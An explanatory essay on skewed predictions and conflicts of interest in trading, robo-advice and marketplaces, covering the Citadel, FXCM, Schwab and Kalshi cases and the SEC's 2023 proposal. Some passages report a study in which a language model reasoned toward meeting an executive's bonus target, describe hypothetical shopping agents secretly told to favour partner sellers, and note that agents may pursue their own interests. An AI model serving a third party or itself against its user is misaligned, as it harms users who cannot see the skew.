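# AI predictors skewed for someone else's gain: conflicts of interest in trading, financial advice and marketplaces

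## What it means for a prediction to serve someone other than its user

People use automated forecasts, rankings and recommendations when they buy shares, choose a flight or ask a chatbot which loan to take out. The firm that runs the system often has a financial stake in the decision. Sometimes it earns more when the customer chooses badly, which is a conflict of interest.

Suppose an app forecasts tomorrow's price of a share, and its owner also sells that share to customers from its own holdings. The owner's model predicts $50.00, but the owner wants to sell, so the app displays $50.10. A customer sees the share on offer at $50.05, expects to make five cents and buys. By the owner's own estimate, she has lost five cents and the owner has gained them. A week later the owner wants the shares back. The model still predicts $50.00, but the app now displays $49.90, and customers sell to the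 owner at $49.95. The share's price moves by a dollar on an ordinary day, so customers don't notice a ten-cent skew.

The app is a *predictor*, a system whose output (a forecast, score, ranking or recommendation) people or programs act on. The *operator* is the firm that deploys the predictor and sets its objective, and the *user* is whoever acts on the output. A *skew* is a systematic shift in the output that benefits someone other than the user, called the *beneficiary*.

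Every forecast is wrong some of the time, and most of that is random error. If the app missed by a dollar in either direction equally often, and the owner traded on the same forecasts as its customers, the misses would roughly cancel over many trades. Some errors run in one direction but still profit nobody. A model trained only on years of rising prices would forecast too high every day, including the days when its owner was trying to buy cheaply. Customers would overpay, but the same mistake would hurt the owner. In the example, however, the forecast ran high while the owner was selling and low once the owner was buying, so the direction of the error followed the owner's interest.

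An operator might discover an accidental bias, notice that it is profitable, and leave it in place. This case falls between accidental and deliberate bias, but it counts as a skew here because the definition depends on who gains. The user loses the same five cents whether or not the operator intended the bias, though intent matters for blame and penalties.

### Who gains

The operator is the obvious beneficiary. *Predictive Data Analytics in Retail Trading* (Cielak, 2026) describes US trading apps that charge no commission. Many of them earn their money from wholesalers, trading firms that pay the apps to send them customers' orders. Such an app earns more when customers trade more, and it can earn more by choosing the wholesaler that pays the highest rebate over the one that offers the customer the best price. Cielak compares this to a taxi whose meter the passenger cannot see and whose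 driver gets a kickback for taking the longer route. The twelve largest US brokerages took in $3.8 billion from such payments in 2021.

An insider can also gain at the expense of their own firm. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tests how language models advise a company when an executive's bonus depends on the decision. In one trial, projected operating income was $9.77 million, $30,000 short of the target that would earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. In its written reasoning, the model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000 and so meet the target, and only then considered the long-term cost. The researchers worry that models can openly cite the bonus as a business reason when they should treat it as an interest to set aside. They do not claim that the model recognises the conflict and hides it, and a single trial cannot show how often models treat a bonus this way.

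A sponsor is an outside party that pays the operator for favourable treatment. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a chatbot could put an advertiser ahead of the user without the user's knowledge. It gives the example of a user asking for small-business loan advice on a platform that has taken funding from payday lenders.

The last possible beneficiary, and the most speculative of the four, is the system itself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists several ways in which an AI agent can favour one party too much, including "the AI agent at the expense of the user" and the developer at the expense of the user. Without anyone being paid, a trained agent may pursue whatever its training rewarded, even if this harms the person it works for. In early 2025, Kolt's law-review article *Governing AI Agents* described the evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest as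 limited but growing.

### How a skew gets in

Some operators could deliberately design an agent to serve someone other than its user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) imagines a shopping agent whose operator has told it to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. The instruction is in the system prompt, text that the operator adds to every conversation and the user normally never sees. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that the user still pays less than the maximum they had set, which makes the scheme hard to notice. For example, a user allows $100, one seller asks $80, and the agent buys from a partner at $90. The user sees a purchase $10 under the limit and has no reason to complain.

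A skew can also arise without anyone writing such an instruction. The operator trains the system to raise revenue, or a proxy for it such as time spent in the app, and the system learns whatever raises that measure. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that commercial chatbots can have this kind of conflict when engagement, retention or satisfaction scores shape their training. Trading apps show how strong the incentive could be. According to research that Cielak collects, alerts tied to a five percent price move raise customers' trading by about 25 percent over the next fifteen minutes. In an experiment on nine thousand users, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that push notifications raised the number of trades by 11 percent and risky positions by 8 percent. Decades of research also link more frequent trading to lower net returns. A system trained on revenue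 per customer would learn to send such alerts even if nobody at the firm had decided that customers should trade more.

Finally, someone can alter a sound model after deployment. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its mathematical model of users and system owners. There, the system first learns an unbiased model, and the bias enters only when the system produces an answer. An auditor who examined the training data and the trained model would find nothing wrong with either. The person who makes the change might be acting for the operator, or might be an employee acting for themselves.

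### Bad luck or bad advice

Economists call this kind of arrangement a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who knows more about it and wants something different. Kolt applies the idea to AI agents and finds two information gaps. The user cannot easily tell beforehand what the agent is good at, or afterwards whether it did the job well.

A skew is hard to detect afterwards because fair predictions also miss. Suppose the customer who paid $50.05 finds the share at $49.20 the next day. A fair model could have missed by that much. To tell bad luck from bad advice, she would need to know the $50.00 that the model produced before the owner shaded it, and only the owner has that figure. Lange similarly argues that chatbot users cannot check whose interest the system serves because they have no access to the developer's training data, evaluations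 or monitoring. They can change their settings or leave, but neither helps against a harm they cannot see.

Aryal and colleagues observe that an owner still needs its system to be good enough that users come back. This rules out crude skews, since an app that was off by five dollars every day would soon have no customers, but it leaves room for small ones.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a classic economics paper, models an adviser who knows something the user does not and can say anything without penalty. The user then takes an action that affects them both. In this model, the further the adviser's interests are from the user's, the less information the advice can carry, even when the user knows about the conflict and interprets the advice as well as possible.

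In a simple example, an adviser knows an investment's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The user wants to invest an amount that matches the score, but the adviser wants the user to invest 5 more than that. If the user believed every number, the adviser would add 5 to each. If the user saw this coming and subtracted 5, the adviser would add 10 instead, and soon the user could learn nothing from the exact numbers.

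A biased adviser can still give credible advice if it is vague. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes from a graduate course at MIT, shows that in this case the scale breaks into bands, each wider than the one below it by four times the adviser's bias. With a bias of 5, the adviser can credibly use at most three words. "Poor" covers scores up to about 13, "middling" runs from there to about 47, and "good" runs from there to 100. The user responds with the midpoint of the band, which is roughly 7, 30 or 73. Suppose an investment scores 45 and the adviser would like the user to put in 50. "Middling" leads the user to put in 30, which is 20 too low for the adviser, while "good" leads to 73, which is 23 too high, so the adviser truthfully says "middling".

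The same rule gives the number of usable words for other biases:

| Adviser's bias (points out of 100) | Most distinct messages a user can trust |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, which carries no information |

*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

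How far the model applies to automated advice depends on whether the user knows the size of the bias, as the model assumes. Such a user corrects for it, so the adviser cannot raise the average investment. In this version of the model the adviser ends up worse off too, because vaguer advice hurts both sides. A skew earns money only from users who underestimate it. Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep quiet about it, since disclosure would take away much of the profit if users understood it.

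Wolitzky notes that advice is worth nothing in equilibrium when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. The share-price app comes close to this case. A customer who knew that the app's owner was on the other side of each trade, and gained whatever she lost, should ignore the forecast.

Comparisons can be more credible than scores. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. If the seller only wants a sale and does not care which good sells, the buyer can believe the seller's statement about which is better. That statement raises the chance of a purchase from one half to two thirds, and both sides benefit. A marketplace that earns the same commission on every product is in a similar position when it ranks them. It loses this credibility once it starts selling one of the products itself.

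### Why most cases come from finance and marketplaces

In both fields the gain is in money, so an investigator can add it up. The operator often holds the opposite position to the user, as a trading firm does when it fills a customer's order itself. Cielak points out that short-dated options and contracts on future events are close to zero-sum, meaning that one side's gains come mostly from the other's losses. Ordinary share ownership, by contrast, can make everyone richer over time as companies grow. Apps now offer these options and contracts next to ordinary shares, with the same prompts.

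According to Kolt's summary of US agency law, someone who acts for another person may not take a material benefit from that person's transactions or support the other side of the deal. Brokers must seek the best execution of a customer's order, and investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest. These duties give regulators a reason to demand records, and courts can enforce them. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* notes that conversational systems currently owe their users no fiduciary duty. Lange argues that developers should owe such a duty when users come to rely on a system over months, and that a developer could breach it even if no user was harmed.

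So the known cases are unrepresentative, because they come from places where somebody had both a reason to look and the power to obtain the files. A lack of cases about chatbots that give health advice, for example, would be only weak evidence that those chatbots aren't skewed.

### What changes when the adviser is a machine

Salespeople have long steered customers towards high-commission products, and much of the law above developed around human advisers. The first difference with an automated adviser is scale. If the share-price app takes five cents a share from one customer, the gain is small. Over ten million shares it comes to $500,000, and the operator need only change one line of code.

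Comparing advice also becomes less useful. Human advisers differ, so a customer who hears two opinions can start to doubt one of them. When everybody gets the same forecast, comparing notes with a neighbour reveals nothing. Personalised systems make comparison difficult too, because each customer sees a prompt built from their own habits and doesn't know what others saw. Kolt also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual means of controlling a human agent, will work well on systems whose decisions people cannot interpret and which act faster than anyone can follow.

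A predictor is also harder to question than a salesman. A customer can ask a broker what commission he earns, and a regulator can ask him under oath, but nobody can question a ranking or a price forecast. A chatbot can answer, but its reply comes from the same system under the same hidden instructions, and researchers still cannot reliably establish what such a system "knows" or whether it reports it accurately. When a brokerage pushes a bad product through a thousand salespeople, any of them might talk to a journalist, whereas perhaps three people know when an operator changes a parameter instead.

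## Order-execution algorithms that took the other side of customers' trades

When someone taps "buy" in a brokerage app, the broker usually sends the order to a wholesaler rather than a stock exchange, and the wholesaler pays the broker for it. An algorithm at the wholesaler decides whether to try to buy the shares on the market for the customer or have the wholesaler sell them to her itself. Taking the other side of the customer's trade in this way is called *internalisation*.

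A wholesaler that internalises orders is in much the same position as the owner of the share-price app. It sells what the customer buys, and its own software sets the price. The software does not display a forecast, but the broker and the customer rely on its price being the best they can get, so the firm can skew that price in the same way.

Citadel Securities, a Chicago trading firm, runs one of these businesses. By 2017 it handled about 35 percent of the shares that US retail investors traded. That January the US securities regulator, the SEC (2017), issued an order about two algorithms the firm had used between late 2007 and January 2010. In those years Citadel's order-handling unit received about 1.2 million orders a day from some 70 brokers. The SEC found that the algorithms had filled or delayed some of these orders without providing, or trying to get, the best price the firm could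 see.

### Two feeds, two prices

At any moment a share has a *bid*, the highest price a buyer will pay, and an *offer*, the lowest price a seller will accept. A buyer who doesn't want to wait pays the offer. Because US shares trade on many exchanges, each exchange sends its best prices to a central processor, which publishes the best bid and offer in the country. The processor's output is called the consolidated feed, and its prices serve as the official benchmark.

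Each exchange also sells a direct feed, which carries every order displayed on that exchange. Direct feeds arrive sooner because they skip the central processor, which in early 2010 took an average of four to five thousandths of a second to combine the data. They also included offers of fewer than 100 shares, which the consolidated feed left out. So a firm that bought direct feeds sometimes knew of a better or worse price than the official one.

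Citadel's two algorithms started working when the feeds disagreed. These are the SEC's own examples, both for a customer who wants to buy:

| | FastFill | SmartProvide |
|---|---|---|
| Best offer on the consolidated feed | $10.01 | $10.01 |
| Best offer on a direct feed | $10.00 | $10.02 |
| What the algorithm did | Sold to the customer at once, at $10.01 or slightly less | Posted an order to buy at a lower price, such as $10.00, and waited |
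| Orders handled, June 2008 to January 2010 | About 2.7 million | About 690,000 |

### FastFill

In the FastFill example, the direct feed showed a seller at $10.00. FastFill didn't buy from that seller or match the price. Instead, Citadel sold the customer its own shares at the official price of $10.01. If she ordered 1,000 shares and at least that many were on offer at $10.00, she paid $10,010 for shares she could have bought for $10,000. Her statement showed only a purchase at $10.01, and the official record would have listed $10.01 as the best price in the country at that moment.

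Citadel often filled orders at slightly better than the official price, which the industry calls *price improvement*. In one of the SEC's illustrations, the discount is a tenth of a cent per share, which would reduce the customer's bill to $10,009. The discount was often smaller than the gap that had triggered FastFill. In this example, the customer pays $9 more than she could have, but the trade counts in the statistics as a $1 saving.

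The firm gained because it had sold at $10.01 shares that it might be able to replace at $10.00. If Citadel did not want to hold the position, FastFill tried to replace the shares immediately by sending the firm's own order to the market at the better price as it filled the customer's. These attempts covered less than 6.9 percent of the shares that FastFill internalised. About 55 percent of the attempts got at least some shares, and the rest got none. The better price was therefore not always available, and some of FastFill's customers lost less than the gap between the feeds suggests.

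The SEC found that FastFill improved the overall price for a substantial number of orders, mostly larger ones, while a substantial number of smaller orders got a worse price. Larger orders could benefit because FastFill filled the whole order at one price, however few shares the market was offering at that price. If the market had 200 shares at $10.00, 300 at $10.01 and 500 at $10.02, buying all 1,000 there would have cost $10,013, compared with at most $10,010 through FastFill.

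### SmartProvide

SmartProvide handled the reverse case, in which the official offer was $10.01 but the best offer on a direct feed was $10.02. Such a gap can mean that the price is rising and the slower official feed has not caught up. A firm that sold at $10.01 might then have to pay $10.02 to replace the shares. SmartProvide posted an order to buy at $10.00, rather than selling at $10.01 or trying to buy at $10.01 on the market. It left the order there for at most one to five seconds, depending on its size.

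The customer had asked to buy immediately but was now waiting for a seller to accept her price. If one did, she saved at least a cent a share. That happened for about 18 percent of the shares, according to reports that Citadel's unit produced at the time. For the rest, the firm's software checked the market again and either bought the shares there or sold them to the customer itself. Citadel internalised about 490,000 of the 690,000 orders this way. If the price had risen to $10.02 in the meantime, a customer buying 1,000 shares paid $10 more than she would have at the official price when her order arrived.

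The SEC found that some of these orders did worse than they would have done without the delay, but it did not publish an average. If 18 percent of the shares saved customers exactly one cent each, an average extra cost above 0.22 cents per share on the other 82 percent would have left customers worse off overall.

Sometimes nothing in the market justified the delay, because for many shares SmartProvide checked the direct feed of only one exchange. It would hold an order back even if a seller on another exchange really was offering shares at $10.01.

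### Choosing the feed trade by trade

A firm that priced every order from the slower feed would gain on some trades and lose on others, since a late price is as likely to be too low as too high. Citadel's FastFill algorithm took the other side immediately when the gap favoured the firm, while its SmartProvide algorithm held back when the gap went against it. The errors therefore favoured the operator, as they did in the share-price app.

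Stanislav Dolgopolov, a regulatory consultant, responded in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Citadel Settlement, Off-Exchange Market Makers, and Giant Brokerages* to a 2016 paper by Robert Bartlett and Justin McCrary, which had concluded that wholesalers could not profitably exploit the slower feed against retail investors. He argues that the paper assumed a firm would pick one feed and stay with it, whereas Citadel's algorithms were "cherry-picking individual trades". He also suggests that another motive for SmartProvide may have been to collect the rebates that exchanges pay to firms that post orders and wait, but the SEC made no such finding.

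The amounts per order were small. Citadel gave up $5.2 million in gains, or about $1.50 for each of the 3.4 million orders in the table. This is only a rough guide to what customers lost, because the SEC has not disclosed how it calculated the $5.2 million. The two algorithms handled about 0.6 percent of the unit's order flow. A customer whose orders went through FastFill once or twice in two years could not have noticed a one-cent skew in her own results, because detecting it would take a very large number of trades.

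### What the SEC charged

Citadel settled for $22.6 million, made up of the $5.2 million in gains, about $1.5 million in interest and a $16 million penalty. It accepted a censure and neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had already discontinued both algorithms.

The SEC charged Citadel with misleading clients. Citadel had told some brokers in writing that a market order was an order to buy or sell at the best price "currently available in the marketplace". The SEC held that this suggested Citadel would either match the best price on the feeds it watched or try to get it, and the two algorithms did neither. The provision the SEC used requires only negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove that anyone at Citadel meant to deceive.

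The SEC did not charge Citadel with breaching the duty of best execution. Dolgopolov finds this omission the most intriguing part of the settlement, because at least one of Citadel's agreements with brokers in those years required best execution. The order therefore does not settle whether the same algorithms would have been lawful if Citadel had described them accurately.

When the SEC (2017) announced the settlement, one of its officials encouraged investors to ask their brokers, and brokers to ask wholesalers, how they determine the best price. Citadel had given the brokers a written answer, but it was misleading. The brokers' customers had no contact with Citadel. The SEC's findings rest on details of what triggered the algorithms and on Citadel's internal reports, and brokers don't receive either with a filled order.

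### The case for internalisation

The SEC's order also contains evidence in favour of internalisation. Citadel filled every retail order it internalised at the official price or better. It often gave a better price because it wanted brokers to keep sending orders, and it sometimes filled more shares at the official price than the market was offering at that price. Brokers can use the wholesalers' payments to help fund commission-free trading. Wholesalers can afford this, according to the usual explanation, because ordinary investors seldom know more than the firm on the other side of the trade. On an exchange, the next order may come from a hedge fund that knows the price is about to move, so sellers ask for a little more as protection.

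Wholesalers also had few chances to exploit the feeds. Dolgopolov cites a study by KCG, itself a large wholesaler, which found that for most shares the two feeds agree 99.9 percent of the time, leaving about 23 seconds of disagreement in a trading day. KCG also cautioned that around 30 percent of trading happens as quotes change, so those seconds matter more than their share of the trading day.

Dolgopolov doubts the price-improvement figures because wholesalers measure improvement against the official price, which may be out of date, as the $9 example shows. He argues that in an extreme case, a few losses of whole cents could wipe out many savings of fractions of a cent.

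For these two algorithms, a rough calculation suggests otherwise. FastFill handled about 0.4 percent of Citadel's orders, so out of 1,000 orders of equal size, four would lose 0.9 cents a share, or 3.6 cents in total. If only half of the other orders received a discount of 0.1 cents a share, they would gain almost 50 cents in total. The inputs are the SEC's illustrative prices, not measured averages, but the savings would have to be much smaller, or the losses much larger, to reverse the result.

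So the defence is probably right that most customers got a fair deal from internalisation as a whole. That doesn't excuse FastFill, because Citadel could have offered the same discounts without it. A firm can treat its customers well on average and still take a little extra from the orders it selects, and this selection is harder to notice when the average is good.

### FXCM and the market maker it did not disclose

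A wholesaler like Citadel can resell what it buys within seconds, so its profit depends mostly on the price of the trade itself. Some brokers keep the position instead. Suppose a customer buys €10,000 at $1.10 from a broker that holds no euros and doesn't buy any to cover the trade. If the euro falls to $1.08 and she sells back, she loses $200 and the broker gains it. If the euro rises two cents instead, the broker owes her $200. A broker that keeps its customers' trades therefore earns more the worse they do, so it profits from advice, delays and prices that hurt them. The broker can remove this conflict by making an offsetting trade with a bank. The bank then bears the gain or loss, and the broker keeps only its markup.

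FXCM, a currency broker in New York, told its customers that it worked in this second way. Until about 2007 it ran a dealing desk that traded against customers. It then moved most of them to a platform it called "No Dealing Desk". FXCM said that banks and other outside market makers (firms that continuously quote buying and selling prices) would take the other side of trades there, and that it would earn only a markup. On its website, it promised "No conflict of interest between broker and trader".

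The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, found that FXCM executives planned an algorithm in 2009 that would trade opposite the firm's customers (*In the Matter of Forex Capital Markets, LLC*). They hired a high-frequency trader to build it and agreed that he would keep 30 percent of the profits and FXCM 70 percent. In early 2010, FXCM's compliance department warned that the arrangement might contradict the firm's advertising. FXCM responded by moving the algorithm into a new company owned by the trader. It lent the company $2 million without interest and housed it rent-free for about a year.

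Officially, the new company paid FXCM a fee of $21 for every million dollars it traded. Both sides understood this as roughly 70 percent of the profit, which implies a profit of about $30 per million, or 30 cents on a customer's $10,000 trade. From 2010 to 2014 the company paid FXCM about $77 million, which at the agreed rates implies roughly $4 trillion of trades.

In return, FXCM tilted its order routing towards the new company:

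- The company won every tie with another market maker.
- It could see the other market makers' quotes in real time.
- FXCM added a smaller markup to its prices than to anyone else's.
- For a time, it could hold a trade briefly and then fill it as of the start or the end of the pause, whichever suited it better.

The smaller markup could make a worse price look like the best one. Suppose a bank offers euros at $1.3000 and FXCM adds $0.0002, while the new company asks $1.30005 and FXCM adds only $0.0001. The customer sees $1.3002 and $1.30015 and gets the second, but with the smaller markup on both she would have bought from the bank at $1.3001. The hold worked against her more directly, because she paid the later price if the euro rose during the pause and the earlier price if it fell.

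FXCM tried to keep the arrangement secret. In 2011 it published a chart of the firms that filled its customers' trades, but it included the largest one only under "All Others". When a list naming that firm circulated in the office, one employee asked whether to black out the name, and another suggested calling the firm "HFT 1".

In late 2012, a user named "fx insider" wrote on a currency-trading forum that FXCM's largest market maker was a small firm that FXCM owned and had set up to trade against its clients. FXCM replied that it did not own the firm. On paper, the trader owned all of it, but FXCM did not mention its own share of the profits. FXCM also denied that the firm could choose which orders to take, but the CFTC later found that it could. When the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, asked about the relationship in 2013 and 2014, FXCM's chief executive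 and compliance staff gave it misleading or false answers.

The CFTC issued its order in February 2017. FXCM, its parent company and two founders agreed to pay a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. This was less than a tenth of what FXCM had received from the trading company, but the broker and the founders also had to permanently give up their CFTC registrations. The CFTC based its case on what FXCM told its customers and the National Futures Association, and the order includes no estimate of what customers lost.

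### Prediction markets with trading arms of their own

A similar question has come up since 2025 about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If someone pays 60 cents for a contract worth a dollar if her team wins, a counterparty has to put up the other 40 cents. A new or obscure market may not have one, so many of these exchanges have a sister company that offers to trade with both buyers and sellers. If that company takes the other side of her bet and her team loses, it gets her 60 cents.

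Kalshi, a US prediction market, has a trading affiliate called Kalshi Trading. The *Hallman v Kalshi complaint* (2025) alleges that Kalshi deceived users by presenting itself as a neutral exchange where independent people trade with one another, while its affiliate acted as "the house". Another class action, reported by Awful Announcing, alleges that Kalshi's affiliates bet against customers whose bets stray from Kalshi's internal estimate of the odds. Any market maker does something like this. If its model gives a team a 55 percent chance of winning, it will sell a contract that pays $1 on a win for 60 cents. More seriously, plaintiffs in the consolidated New York lawsuits allege that affiliated and outside market makers received fee discounts, revenue shares and better technical access than ordinary users, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Market Makers And Emerging Disclosure Risks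 Facing Prediction Markets* (2026). Steptoe described those suits as still pending in November 2026.

Kalshi confirms that the affiliate exists but denies the rest. Its co-founder Luana Lopes Lara called the November 2025 suit baseless and wrote that Kalshi Trading gets no preferential treatment, is "not profitable", and accounted for less than 6 percent of the market-making volume in sports that month. O'Boyle (2025), in *Kalshi Co-Founder Says In-House Trading Arm ‘Not Profitable’*, calculated that 6 percent would be about $310 million. He notes that she did not say whether "not profitable" included costs such as salaries, and that the affiliate's share may be higher outside sports, where market makers are needed more because there is usually less trading.

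The claim is plausible, because users are more likely to accept a market maker's offer when it has priced the contract badly. But an unprofitable affiliate could still have privileges, and an exchange that needs trading volume could accept the affiliate's losses. The public record therefore establishes that an affiliate trades against users, but not that it does so on unfair terms.

In July 2026 the CFTC proposed rules for such affiliates. *CFTC Rule Proposal* (O'Boyle, 2026) reported that the agency knew of about eight in-house market makers. In *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026), the CFTC acknowledges that common ownership may benefit markets but worries about how an exchange will enforce its rules against its own affiliate. It decided against proposing an outright ban because a new market needs quotes to attract volume, and outside firms are reluctant to quote prices until there is some.

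The proposal would instead let an affiliate trade only as a market maker, under conditions described in National Law Review's *Vertical Integration Under Scrutiny*. The affiliate would have to quote both sides continuously, and the exchange would have to fill its orders after all others at the same price, whereas FXCM's partner always won ties. Before a customer's first order in each session, the exchange would have to tell her about the affiliate in plain language, and she would have to acknowledge the notice.

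The affiliate also could not bet on an outcome, except as a by-product of quoting both sides. This condition will be the hardest to enforce, because a deliberate bet looks the same from outside as a position left over from market making. The CFTC considered a fixed limit on positions but decided against proposing one, since even an honest market maker can end up holding mostly one side. The proposal would therefore make each exchange appoint an independent firm to monitor the affiliate and certify every year that it meets the conditions.

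## A robo-adviser's cash allocation and the conflict rule the SEC withdrew

Citadel's and FXCM's customers chose what to buy, and the firms' software affected only the price they got. A *robo-adviser* also chooses the investments. The client answers questions about her goals, when she will need the money and how much risk she can bear. The software then picks a mix of funds and trades automatically to keep the mix steady. In the US, the operator of a robo-adviser is an investment adviser and owes the client a fiduciary duty.

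In 2015, Charles Schwab, one of the largest US brokerages, launched a robo-adviser called Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which charged no advisory fee. In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges about the cash the service held for clients.

### How a portfolio with no fee earned money

Every portfolio kept between 6 and 29.4 percent of the client's money in cash from March 2015 to November 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved this cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out. Schwab kept the difference between the interest the bank earned on the loans and the interest it paid clients, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

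Suppose a client invests $100,000. Without any cash, her portfolio would hold 60 percent shares, earning 7 percent a year, and 40 percent bonds, earning 3 percent, for an overall return of 5.4 percent. The robo-adviser instead holds $10,000 of the bond money as cash at 0.5 percent, which lowers her overall return to 5.15 percent. If the software restores the same mix every year, she has about $165,200 after ten years instead of $169,200, so the cash has cost her about $4,000.

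If the bank earns 3 percent on its loans, it makes $250 from her cash in the first year. She gives up the same amount, 0.25 percent of her portfolio, by holding cash instead of bonds. She would have done equally well with a rival that held no cash and charged a 0.25 percent fee, but the rival would have looked more expensive in a comparison of fees.

The cost grows with the share of cash. These figures use the same returns and take the cash out of bonds each time:

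| Share held in cash | Cost per year, as a share of the portfolio | Cost over ten years on $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.15% | $2,400 |
| 10% | 0.25% | $4,000 |
| 29.4% | 0.74% | $11,400 |

Cash does better than bonds in some years. If bonds lost 5 percent, the client with $10,000 in cash would be $550 better off than if she had held bonds, enough to make up for more than two years of the usual cost. So she could learn little from any one year's results about whether the cash was good for her.

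### How Schwab set the cash share

Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash, and that the robo-adviser would seek optimal returns. The SEC alleged that Schwab set the cash levels in advance to guarantee its affiliate a certain amount of revenue.

A firm could set its cash allocation by working backwards from a revenue target. If it wants to earn 0.25 percent of each portfolio and its bank makes 2.5 percent on cash, it needs clients to hold 10 percent in cash. If the bank's margin fell to 1.25 percent, the firm would need 20 percent, even though nothing about the clients had changed.

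Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money without reducing their risk, which is often why investors hold cash. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said that the amount of cash was in reality "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

The software did what its operator told it to do. A test of whether it kept each portfolio at its target would have found no fault, because the skew was in the target. A client could see how much cash she held, but not why. The holding itself was not suspicious, because advisers with no bank to supply with deposits also recommend some cash.

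The SEC could see more than Schwab's clients could. Its examiners had inspected the Schwab companies, and those examinations contributed to the investigation. The central evidence was the firm's internal analysis, which clients could not have reconstructed from their account statements.

### A charge about disclosure

The SEC charged Schwab with failing to tell clients the truth about the cash. Schwab had advertised a service with no hidden fees and had not told clients that the cash would reduce their returns. The SEC did not decide that an adviser may never consider its own revenue when setting a cash allocation. Under the Advisers Act, the US law that governs investment advisers, a firm must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully and fairly.

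To settle the charge, the Schwab subsidiaries accepted a censure and an order to stop violating the Act's antifraud provisions. They paid about $52 million in gains and interest and a $135 million penalty, and agreed to hire a consultant to review their disclosures, advertising and related procedures. The settlement did not require Schwab to hold less cash.

Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings. In its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022), the company said it was proud of a product that let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for letting Schwab hold some of their money in cash. It also said that cash belongs in any sound investment strategy and that it did not hide earning revenue from its services.

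The first part of this defence is partly persuasive. An adviser has to earn money, and the client in the example loses no more by holding the cash than she would by paying a 0.25 percent fee. A client who understood this exchange might reasonably accept it. But clients could judge it only if they knew what the cash cost them, and Schwab had described the allocation as the result of a search for the best returns.

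The statement ends with a notice to investors that covers most of what was missing. It says that Schwab earns income from the cash and that the cash lowers performance "under certain market conditions". According to the SEC, Schwab's own data had shown that the cash lowered performance under *most* conditions. So a client who read the notice carefully would learn about the conflict but could still underestimate how much it cost her.

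### The 2023 proposal

In July 2023, the SEC proposed rules under which disclosure would not have been enough for some conflicts of this kind. The proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), used Schwab as an example of how such technology can advance a firm's interests at its investors' expense. A firm would have had to check whether its software put the firm's interests ahead of investors' and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

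Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, argued in *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that firms should meet this obligation whatever technology they use. Crenshaw (2023), in *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data*, pointed out that an investor who once heard recommendations from a person may now get push notifications designed to affect her trading.

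The SEC doubted that disclosure would work here because software can contact investors very often, draw on huge datasets and adjust to each person's behaviour. An accurate notice might also have to be long and technical, and would keep changing. The SEC also worried that an algorithm could drift towards recommending investments that earned the firm more, and that a chatbot, an app and a robo-adviser could all pass on the skewed advice.

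The proposal would have applied when a firm used a "covered technology" in an "investor interaction". A covered technology was any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". Investor interactions included sending messages, advertising and managing a client's account. The proposal would also have covered a human broker who emailed a recommendation produced by a model.

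These are some of the SEC's own examples:

| Inside the proposal | Outside the proposal |
|---|---|
| A spreadsheet that uses past market returns to recommend a mix of assets | A web page that shows an account's balance and past performance |
| Software that studies a customer's browsing and sends her selected research reports | A model that predicts whether she would qualify for a credit card |
| A chatbot that answers questions about when to buy an investment | A chatbot that resets passwords |
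| Game-like prompts that encourage customers to trade | Software that routes customers' orders |

The last exclusion meant the proposal would not have covered routing decisions like those described in the previous section. The SEC treated order routing as a back-office process and noted that brokers already owe their customers a duty of best execution.

For brokers, the rules would have protected only people investing for personal, family or household purposes. For advisers, they would have covered all clients, as well as investors in the funds those advisers managed.

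### Finding and removing a conflict

A firm would first have had to evaluate each covered technology, including by testing it, to see whether its use involved a conflict. The firm would then have had to act only if the conflict put its own interests ahead of investors', so many conflicts would have required no change. Using a model to find people who might open an account, for example, might not have required any. But the SEC saw a possible conflict if a firm programmed its chatbot to approach only people who were identified from online data as heavy gamblers, because they might buy risky products that earned the firm more.

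The proposal would have covered unintentional conflicts too. In another of the SEC's examples, a firm's algorithm compares similar investment products using old, higher costs for its rivals' products and new, lower costs for its own, so it recommends the firm's products even though nobody designed it to. The proposal would have required the firm to fix this. If the data error had favoured a rival, the proposal would not have applied, although the firm's ordinary duties to its clients still would. The SEC's distinction is similar to the one between a skew and an error that profits nobody.

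The SEC suggested measuring a conflict's effect with A/B testing, in which a firm gives two groups of customers different versions of a feature and compares the results. A trading app could send one group alerts chosen by a model trained to raise revenue, and another group alerts chosen without regard to revenue. If the first group traded more and earned less after costs, the firm would have evidence that its model benefited the firm at its customers' expense.

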